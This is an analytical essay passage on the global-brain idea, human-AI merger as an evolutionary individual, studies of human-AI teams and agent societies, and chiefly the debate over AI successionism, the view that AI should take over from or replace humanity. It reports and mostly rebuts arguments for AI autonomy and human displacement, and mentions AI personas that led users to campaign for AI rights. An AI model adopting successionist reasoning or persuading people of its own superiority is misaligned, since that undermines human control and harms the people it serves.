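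Goertzel also returns to the subject in his book *The Consciousness Explosion*. In the 1990s he expected the Web to become a mind of its own before people joined it. He now expects early AGI systems, narrower AI programs and groups of people to form a global brain together. He expects this network, rather than any single AGI, to become superintelligent. Its members might form what he calls a "mindplex", a collection of minds that can put thoughts directly into each other, borrow each other's goals, or merge temporarily.

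Goertzel thinks a machine takeover looks different if humans are "becoming the machines". In his view, if the change is slow enough, it will feel like growing into a new kind of humanity instead of being pushed aside by something alien. It may well feel like that, but people could also lose their influence slowly and comfortably, so the feeling is a poor guide to what has happened. A slow change would also require someone to hold the machines back, as de Garis had pointed out. Goertzel himself complains that large technology companies and some governments are pushing towards a Singularity that they control, which makes it doubtful that the people in his network would set its speed.

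### One evolutionary individual

In September 2025, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual, meaning a unit on which natural selection acts as a whole. An animal is one, although it descends from cells that once lived separately. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces a passage in which Rainey and Hochberg imagine an AI system embedded across the world that learns from humanity and comes to shape it, but does not copy itself.

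The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes AI's existing influence on people's choice of partners, careers and education as an early sign of such a network. It raises the possibility that people might one day supply the reproduction and energy while AI serves as the informational hub.

The idea resembles Turchin's metasystem transition, but Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, says that the combination of human and AI must itself reproduce and pass on its traits. A single worldwide system that people keep updating has no offspring, so selection cannot favor it over others of its kind. It could change how humans evolve, but Rainey places it largely outside the transitions he describes. A lone global brain would therefore not meet his condition, however closely it connected its members.

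He describes two ways of passing it. AI systems might reproduce and evolve by themselves, then form lasting partnerships with people, as some microbes have done with each other. Or children might inherit AI from their parents. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey had already suggested that this second way would require little. If society gave every child a device with algorithms copied and combined from the parents' devices, each pairing of person and AI would have descendants that resembled it. Selection could then favour some pairings over others.

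It is hard to imagine parents passing an AI model on to their children, because a human generation takes 25 years or more, while AI companies release new models every few months. If a company replaced its model twice a year, the parents' version would be fifty versions out of date by the time their child had children. Parents could more sensibly pass on stored information and settings, which Rainey allows for.

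Rainey's example of a business seems more realistic. A firm that kept its routines, training and decision-making in a portable AI system could copy these to a new site and recruit new people. The market would favour the firms that copied themselves best. Rainey expects such firms to select and keep people who comply with the AI's routines.

When two microbes joined to form the ancestor of our cells, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they made the AI, because selection would not depend on who made whom.

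Hochberg is calmer, and says in the institute's account that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since many great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and still led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But a stable organisation can be a bad one for the people in it. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that the two biologists hope people can steer the process towards cooperation while keeping human agency. *Cognition spaces* (2026) says this would require ways to align the partners' incentives and suppress conflict between them, and that people otherwise risk harmful dependence or a loss of autonomy.

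Even a successful merger of humans and AI might not produce a mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what more a human-AI combination would need to be a cognitive individual as well as an evolutionary one. The distinction is useful because some evolutionary individuals, such as oak trees, don't think.

David Ronfeldt doubts that there will be just one such system. In 2007 Heylighen argued that global communication would make people's preferences and standards more alike, making rival superorganisms unlikely. In *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, Ronfeldt replies that by 2025 the opposite had clearly happened, and that the rise of China had sharpened disagreement over which values are universal. He expects five to ten large AI-based entities, partly by analogy with the Earth's tectonic plates and the religions of the ancient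 world. His objection to Heylighen is a good one, though the analogies don't prove anything about the number. Several rival networks would also restore the competition that a single planetary system lacks, along with the danger of conflict.

### Experiments with people and AI

Many experiments bear on Heylighen's claim that people equipped with machines will always do better than machines alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

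To compare different tasks, they divided each difference in average performance by the spread of the scores. On this scale, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone. They scored 0.46 higher than the better partner when that was the person, and 0.54 lower when it was the AI.

Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference. The last column gives the score a team could reach if people and AI made mistakes independently and the team always knew which to believe.

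| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

Both teams could gain from combining their judgments, because each partner was sometimes right when the other was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. People were barely better than chance at judging the hotel reviews, and they probably overruled the AI when it was right.

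In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reported a much larger set of results in *AutoAnalysis*, this time only for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 70 percent of unassisted people. But in the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Teams that divided the work, for instance by giving people and AI different parts of the task, did better than teams that did not.

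AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some figures are probably wrong. Still, the overall pattern matches the earlier study, which used almost entirely different experiments. This pattern is strong evidence against Heylighen's "always", and it suggests that adding a person will make the result worse more often as AI overtakes people at more tasks, unless the teams learn to divide the work well.

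These experiments provide less evidence about people's place in the network as a whole. In nearly all the teams in the 2024 study, a person made the final decision, and someone else had already decided what counted as a good result. A person who is no help in spotting fake reviews of a hotel may still be the one who knows whether it is worth visiting.

### Two million agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, should be a good place to test whether connecting many minds is enough to create a higher intelligence. It has more than two million agents, which post, comment and vote without a person writing each message. Evans and colleagues call it an "embryonic" glimpse of a future society of agents.

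Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, checked whether this society is smarter than its members. They placed their own agents on Moltbook, disguised as ordinary participants, and had them post three kinds of task:

- **Hard questions:** they posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic problems. No agent commented on 98.4 percent of the posts, and the discussions reached the right answer on only 0.14 percent of the questions. Working alone, GPT-5.2 got 7.0 percent right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 15.7 percent.
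- **Scattered facts:** they posted 103 easy arithmetic problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. Ninety-three posts got no reply from other agents. Of the 12 replies that attempted a solution, 11 were correct.
- **Counting:** they posted a number and asked others to continue the sequence. Thirty-five of 50 posts got no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies continued it correctly.

The group failed mostly because agents did not reply. The arithmetic replies show that agents could combine information from several sources when they did. But discussion did not help with the hard questions. Thirty-five of them drew comments, and the discussions solved three, while the two models alone solved five and seven of the same 35. That sample is too small to show how much worse the group was. More than three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, often praise or expressions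 of interest.

The study is good evidence against the old argument that connecting ten billion people would be enough for them to organise themselves into something like a brain. It doesn't show that groups of agents are useless, because nobody had given Moltbook's agents a shared goal or a reason to help. Agents with assigned roles can check each other's work, as they did on the Remote Labor Index. Like Moltbook's agents, Wikipedia's volunteers had no assigned roles, but they had articles that needed work and usually wanted to improve them.

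### Sameness and the need for variety

A crowd is wise only if its members think differently and form their opinions independently. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do. They gave more than 70 models 100 requests that each had many possible good answers, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. A program then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts.

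Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most answers compared it to a river. Models from an American and a Chinese company used some of the same phrases to describe a set of iPhone cases.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the similarity scores lack a fair comparison. Any two descriptions of a phone case will mention phones and cases, for example, which makes them similar even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers to the same request that expressed clearly different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but less than the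 raw scores suggest. They also point out that nobody gave the same requests to people, so there is no way to tell whether people would have written about rivers too, as they might well have.

Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Even so, "river" appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 time metaphors they collected from 15 newer models, and in 90.2 percent of a set of answers from the original study. They are right that this does not establish a hive mind, but it does show that asking many models can be a poor way to get different ideas.

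Sameness matters more when people rely on models for judgements. Suppose 25 advisers estimate a number, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The average of their 25 estimates is then no more accurate than the average of estimates from two independent advisers. The similarity scores do not measure this correlation, because two texts can sound alike and reach different conclusions, or sound different and share a mistake. To measure it, researchers would have to compare the models' errors on questions with known answers.

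The two teams also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues want developers to train models to give more varied answers, so that users do not have to seek variety themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the request, which anyone can do with little effort, reliably makes the answers more varied. But a user who sees only one answer cannot tell that thousands of others received nearly the same one, and so has little reason to ask for something different.

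## Should AI inherit the world? The dispute of 2013 to 2026

Moravec expected his "mind children" to displace us and thought people should bow out gracefully, but he could not build them himself. In the 2010s, people who ran or advised AI companies began to express similar views, which are called successionism. In the mild form of successionism, AI makes the important decisions and people live under its rule. In the strict form, a world with AI and no people would be acceptable, or even an improvement. Supporters do not always say which form they mean, and the strict form needs much stronger arguments than the mild one.

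### The quarrel between Page and Musk

In the best-known episode, Elon Musk and Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, argued at a party in Napa Valley, California. Musk feared that AI might replace people. Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone prejudiced in favour of their own species. Published accounts disagree about when this happened and what Page thought.

The physicist Max Tegmark, a guest at the party, dates it to 18 July 2015 in *Life 3.0* (2017) and describes a circle of listeners that grew as the debate went on into the early hours. Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form. He thought the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free. He worried mainly that fear of AI would delay this or lead to a military takeover of the technology.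 Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about.

The biographer Walter Isaacson places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), he writes that Page asked why machine consciousness would not be just as valuable as human consciousness. Tegmark, however, remembers Page saying over dinner that the question of machine consciousness was a red herring.

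Musk gave the harshest version in April 2026, while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he told the court that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine so long as AI survived. This differs from the position Tegmark describes, because someone can be sure that things will turn out well without accepting human extinction.

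The testimony is also the weakest evidence. Musk gave it more than a decade after the argument, in a case where he wanted the jury to believe that he had helped found OpenAI to protect humanity. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist. Tegmark wrote within two years of the argument and gives an exact day, so 2015 is the more likely date, unless the two men had the same argument twice. That is quite possible, since Isaacson says Musk raised the subject almost obsessively when he stayed at Page's house. Tegmark was not neutral either, because Musk had pledged money in January 2015 for a research programme run by Tegmark's institute.

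### From forecast to programme

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, has argued for succession more openly than Page. He shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on reinforcement learning, which trains programs through rewards. In 2023 he said that succession to AI was inevitable. *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a critical article in Truthdig, reports that he accepted that the machines might "displace us from existence" and said that people should not resist. He was milder at a University of Toronto event the same year, where, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI systems autonomy one day.

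By 2025 Richard Sutton was mostly recommending an attitude towards AI. He told a conference in Edmonton that people should face it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", and he opposed regulation based on fear. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he also favoured "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. That sounds like coexistence, which is hard to reconcile with humans being displaced from existence.

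Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began in 2022 as an online movement for developing AI as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posts as Based Beff Jezos. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes him arguing from thermodynamics that the universe favours matter that captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. He wants people to help this process along. Even if the physics is right, it is a strange guide to what to do, because destruction can produce entropy faster than activities people value, as when a library burns down instead of being used for reading.

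Verdon has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by the journalist Sigal Samuel, lists Verdon's prominent admirers. The investor Marc Andreessen counted e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". Sam Altman of OpenAI told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me". Garry Tan, head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his profile and invested in Verdon's company.

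This shows the label was fashionable, but it is poor evidence that these men want AI to replace humanity. Altman's post is a joke about speed. Kulveit also quotes Andreessen's manifesto, which says that people will always be the masters of technology, nearly the opposite of succession.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has turned the idea into a programme. He wants people to work out what would make an AI a "worthy successor", one so valuable that we would want it to take our place. Sutton was the guest on his podcast episode *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, one of a series on the subject.

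In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences, which Samuel attended. The guests included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it, and asked whether something else might carry it better. Brad Carson, a former congressman, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

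They also disagreed with each other. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist proposed merging humans with AI and then letting the AI direct its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group of people to survive. A researcher from a major AI company thought it would be all right if nobody did. He said that AI had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

Samuel concludes that successionism is not a fringe view. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Lanier told *The Wall Street Journal* that only a small number of people believe humans should get out of AI's way, but that they hold very influential positions. The symposium cannot settle how common the view is, because Faggella chose the guests. There appears to be no sound survey of the question, in AI companies or anywhere else. A useful one would pick people at random and ask separately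 whether they expect AI to replace humanity and whether they would like it to, since many who expect it dread it.

In 2014 Musk wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but that this looked increasingly probable. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. He used the comparison again in October 2026, and its meaning is disputed. The phrase alone does not show whether he approves of the handover, so listeners can easily mistake a forecast for a wish. His court testimony in April suggested that he does not approve, since he said his brain-implant company, Neuralink, was meant to make AI safe through a symbiosis of humans and AI. But he also runs a company that is trying to build AGI.

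### Better lives for better minds

The philosopher Derek Shiller gave the most careful argument for replacing humanity in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). In outline, it runs:

1. If we can make the world much better for those who come after us, at a fairly small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do so.
2. We will probably be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits we choose.
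3. We could therefore give them much better lives than humans have.
4. They would need resources that future humans would otherwise use.
5. So we should arrange our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them.

If future lives matter, and artificial lives could be far better than ours, it is not obvious why the future should be human. A person can accept that AI should replace humans without hating humanity or wanting anyone killed, because people could stop having children.

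The fourth step is open to doubt. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so beings that don't need air or farmland could leave us the planet and still use almost all of that light. The argument would then support creating them in addition to us. Shiller could reply that even our tiny share would support many happy artificial lives, so total happiness would still be higher without us. That follows if only the total matters, but the same premise implies that the authorities should evict a contented family whenever a happier one wants its house.

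The third step fails if the artificial beings feel nothing. Shiller was writing about beings with good lives, so this worry does not refute him, but it affects anyone who wants to act on his conclusion. Suppose humanity's future is worth 1, a world of conscious successors is worth 10, and a world of unconscious ones is worth 0. If the successors have a 30 percent chance of being conscious, replacing ourselves now has an expected value of 3. A successionist who goes by expected value would therefore choose replacement, despite a 70 percent chance that the resulting world would be worth nothing.

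Waiting is better even by that standard. If we first find out whether the successors are conscious and replace ourselves only if they are, the expected value is 3.7, because we keep our own future in the other cases. Waiting is still better unless the delay destroys nearly a fifth of the value. A successionist might answer that nobody will ever find out, but then the case for replacement rests on a guess that can never be checked, and a mistake could not be reversed.

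Consciousness might not be enough to make AI an acceptable successor, either. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, lists other things that would make it more acceptable. One is that the AIs are clearly many distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a model can run at once, but together they might resemble a hive mind more than a nation. Alexander also asks whether the successors would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Any capable machine would study physics, because physics is useful for almost every goal, but it might not make music, which may have grown out of particular features of human life.

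### Who makes the successor worthy

Shiller's second step works only if we can choose our successors' traits, which developers cannot yet do reliably even with current models. Samuel reports that some successionists also object to trying, arguing that it would be wrong to align AIs with human values if the AIs could become our moral superiors.

This is difficult to reconcile with the demand for a *worthy* successor. If a machine takes over and fills the galaxy with something that seems pointless to us, we have failed by the standard of human values. But if human values are not the standard, the machine's values may be better than ours, and no result could count as a failure. Faggella's approach is more reasonable than leaving the matter to chance, since he at least asks what we should look for. But anyone who takes his question seriously has a reason to delay building a successor until there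 is an answer.

Successionists can reply that superior minds would discover moral truths we have missed, as people eventually recognized that slavery was wrong. They might, but Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a reason not to count on it. Kulveit notes that some people have already formed emotional dependencies on personas of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and campaigned for AI rights at the personas' urging. He warns that a much more capable system could persuade us that it is morally superior when it is not.

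He also accuses successionists of switching between a modest claim, that some kind of succession may happen one day and might even be desirable, and a bold one, that the kinds likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. Arguments such as Shiller's support at most the modest claim, because a company racing its competitors does not choose its model's traits to make the model happy.

### Are they our children?

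Moravec called future robots our progeny, and Sutton likewise says that AI will be like children, whom parents guide and then let become their own people. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described AI as the beginning of a new stage of the universe. In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things all copy themselves without understanding how they work. Now, he said, intelligence is becoming something that people design and understand, and AIs will go on to design other AIs.

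Current AI fits the last stage poorly. Engineers design the training process, but they cannot fully explain what the resulting model has learned. By Sutton's distinction, they are still closer to parents than to designers. He could say that understanding will come later, but then the great transition has not begun.

He also said that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as something alien. This weakens his case, because if we are free to decide whether they are our children, that kinship cannot oblige us to hand them the world.

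Patel did not think kinship would settle the question anyway. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would happily hand power to future Nazis just because they were descendants. He thought we should give AI good values, as parents do with children, without planning its whole future. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel said no, but that people still manage to raise children to be honest and to refuse to do harm.

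In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery defends her preference for our actual descendants to spread across the planets, even if they did so more slowly and produced fewer "utils" (units of welfare) than an advanced AI would. But she agrees that if human extinction were nearly inevitable anyway, it would be worth trying to build a worthy AI successor.

Successionists can reasonably reply that our distant descendants may be as foreign to us as any AI. A person living a million years from now might share none of our customs and few of our values. Preferring that person to a machine trained on our books can look like a mere preference for DNA. This argument is strongest for the very distant future and weak for the next fifty years, when AI would replace people alive today or their children and grandchildren.

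### Inevitability and consent

Sutton's main argument, which he also gave Patel, has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so superintelligence will follow.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

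Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument, but they are less certain than Sutton suggests. If each had a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be about 66 percent.

The first step of his argument also gives his conclusion too little support. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, even though they had not first agreed on how to run the world. A similar agreement on superintelligence would be much harder to reach and enforce, because superintelligence would be far more tempting than a refrigerant. But it would not be impossible, and countries would only have to agree on one thing.

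The conclusion also covers two very different outcomes, one in which machines take over and one in which people change themselves and stay in charge. Sutton could be right that one or the other will happen and still have given no reason to accept a machine takeover.

Others go further than Sutton. Info-Tech Research Group's podcast introduced the economist Robin Hanson as someone who thinks AI will inevitably replace humans, "almost certainly as a species". In *The future of AI is already written*, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil argue that our only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution ourselves or wait for others to begin it.

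Even if replacement were certain, it would not follow that we should welcome or hasten it. Every patient eventually dies, but that would not excuse a doctor who hastened a healthy patient's death. It also matters a great deal whether replacement comes in ten years or ten thousand, and what replaces us. Believing that replacement is inevitable can help bring it about, because people will not resist if they think resistance is useless.

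The best successionist reply is that predicting succession helps us prepare for it. If it is coming anyway, we can influence its form only by taking part. That is a sound reason to work on making AI better, and it applies equally to people who hope succession never happens.

Near the end of the interview, Sutton said that change should be voluntary. This is his most attractive suggestion, but it conflicts with his claim that succession is inevitable, because an inevitable succession would happen even if people refused. Voluntary succession in its strict form would also need everyone to agree. If 99 percent of the world's 8.3 billion people chose to have no children, the remaining 83 million, about the population of Germany, could keep the species going.

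Kulveit makes consent one of his main objections. He argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would probably come about through force or trickery. He also says that extinction would betray our ancestors, who struggled and suffered to get us here. That argument is weaker, because our ancestors wanted many other things that we feel free to ignore, such as the survival of their religions and kingdoms.

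Sutton responds to such complaints that most people have never had much control. They do not decide who has nuclear weapons, and citizens hardly control their own governments. He finds the present state of the world "pretty bad" and is therefore open to change. He also warns against feeling entitled to have things our way because we were here first. But people with little say in the world have reason to want more, and their past lack of control does not justify giving them none. Patel replied that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer.

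### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

Page's insult contains a serious argument. Animal-rights philosophers had used "speciesism" since the 1970s to mean giving less weight to a creature's suffering only because of its species. If pain matters in a person, the same pain should matter in a pig. By the same reasoning, if a machine can feel, its feelings should count as much as ours, and discounting them because they occur in silicon is prejudice.

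This argument is strong, but it does not justify succession. It shows that a conscious machine would deserve protection, and protecting it does not require removing anyone else. People who oppose racism condemn the idea that one people should make way for another, especially when someone justifies it by calling the newcomers superior. Faggella, as Kulveit quotes him, hopes for minds "above man as man is above rodents". Anyone who says that humans should give way because such minds rank higher is judging beings by their kind, which the charge of speciesism was supposed to forbid.

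Successionists could escape the charge of prejudice by answering that they rank beings by what they can experience and achieve, regardless of species. But they would then have to explain why the same ranking does not apply among people, whose capacities also differ, since nobody thinks that a brilliant composer has a right to a less gifted neighbour's food.

There is also a case for some partiality toward humans. A father who saves his own daughter from a fire before a stranger's is not claiming that she is worth more. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Human Prejudice" (2006) that loyalty to humanity can be reasonable in a similar way. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us, and thought that a person asked to help them could properly side with humanity.

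Partiality has limits, and critics of successionism should accept them. A father may save his own daughter from a fire first, but he may not push another child back into it. Loyalty to humanity could therefore justify refusing to be replaced, but it would not justify creating millions of suffering machines and ignoring them. If AI systems become conscious, people who want to keep them as tools will face a serious problem. Page's question will then have some force, even though his conclusion does not follow.

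### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, who helped develop the argument about gradual disempowerment, published an account in October 2025 of why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true. People who build AI usually know the argument that it might be disastrous, but they also want to think well of themselves. Kulveit describes other sources of tension. People find it sad to expect their skills to become worthless and dreadful to think about extinction. They also want to be on the winning side, and they have grown up believing that technological progress is good.

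Successionism relieves all of these tensions at once. If AI is our rightful heir, the people building it are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good. Kulveit thinks the ideology combines older ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism, the comparison of AI to our children and the belief that history has a direction. He expects the tension to be greatest among those closest to building AGI. AI models may also spread the idea, since personas that claim to be conscious or talk about a partnership with humanity can attract people who then defend them.

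The account is plausible, though it explains the spread of successionism better than its origin. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when nobody was close to building AGI and he had little to feel guilty about. The account also leaves out people who were persuaded by arguments like Shiller's.

A commenter on Kulveit's essay objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety, since they too get to be heroes in a story about the fate of the world. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the spread of beliefs in doom. His essay gives its arguments against successionism only in an appendix, so readers could easily mistake his explanation of why people hold the view for a refutation of it.

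His account does affect how much weight we should give to the number of people who accept successionism. Suppose 30 out of 100 AI researchers would accept it if it were true, and 25 would accept it even if it were false, because it is comforting. Learning that a researcher accepts it should then multiply our odds that it is true by only 1.2. We still have to judge the researcher's arguments on their merits. The same goes for a critic who has built a career on opposing AI.

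### Replacement by transformed humans

Émile Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the word "successionism", as used by Samuel and the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, wrongly suggests that only a few extremists want something to replace humanity. In Torres's view, most of Silicon Valley's influential thinkers want posthumans to take over. They differ from AI successionists, Torres argues, only in wanting to become those posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds.

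The essay gives the example of Altman, who has said that merging with machines is the way for humans to survive superintelligence. He also signed up with Nectome, a company that hoped to preserve brains for later uploading. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that uploads might someday help humanity go beyond its physical limits.

Torres divides the agenda into two steps: creating or becoming a posthuman species, and then replacing humanity with that species. What Torres calls the coexistence view accepts the first step but rejects the second. Torres dismisses this view as wholly implausible and argues that ordinary humans would soon die out, because they would be useless to posthumans and would use resources that posthumans could spend on other things.

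Torres is right that the label hides an important group. At the New York symposium, the biologist who wanted a merger expected it to leave out many people. It would hardly matter to them that their replacements used to be human. Bernal saw the same problem in 1929.

But Torres also calls people "pro-extinctionist" for wanting something that might cause extinction, which is unfair to those who want humans to survive. The essay says that Amodei would probably never publicly say that our species should die out. Transhumanists who want humanity to continue can answer, as Humanity+ does, that becoming posthuman should be optional. On this view, those who decline keep their rights, as people who refuse medical treatment do.

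That answer is about how posthumans ought to behave, whereas Torres's argument is about how they would behave. The argument is less certain than Torres claims, because humans who were useless to posthumans would not necessarily be in their way. Whales were in the greatest danger while people wanted their oil, and most countries stopped hunting them commercially after other products had replaced the oil. Animals that live where people want to farm have done much worse. Humans' fate would probably depend on how much room posthumans wanted and whether they cared about humans. Transhumanists who favour coexistence would have to secure both room for humans and posthumans' concern for them before anyone became powerful enough to ignore any agreement.

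### Commitments to human control

In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders and several governments publicly took the opposite side from the successionists. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, The Next Web reported. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted.

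These statements reject even the mild form of successionism, in which people survive but no longer make the decisions. None of them is binding, and "human control" is ambiguous enough to include a dictator who governs through AI. A company could also technically keep its promise while its managers approved whatever their AI systems recommended, which is how gradual disempowerment would probably begin.
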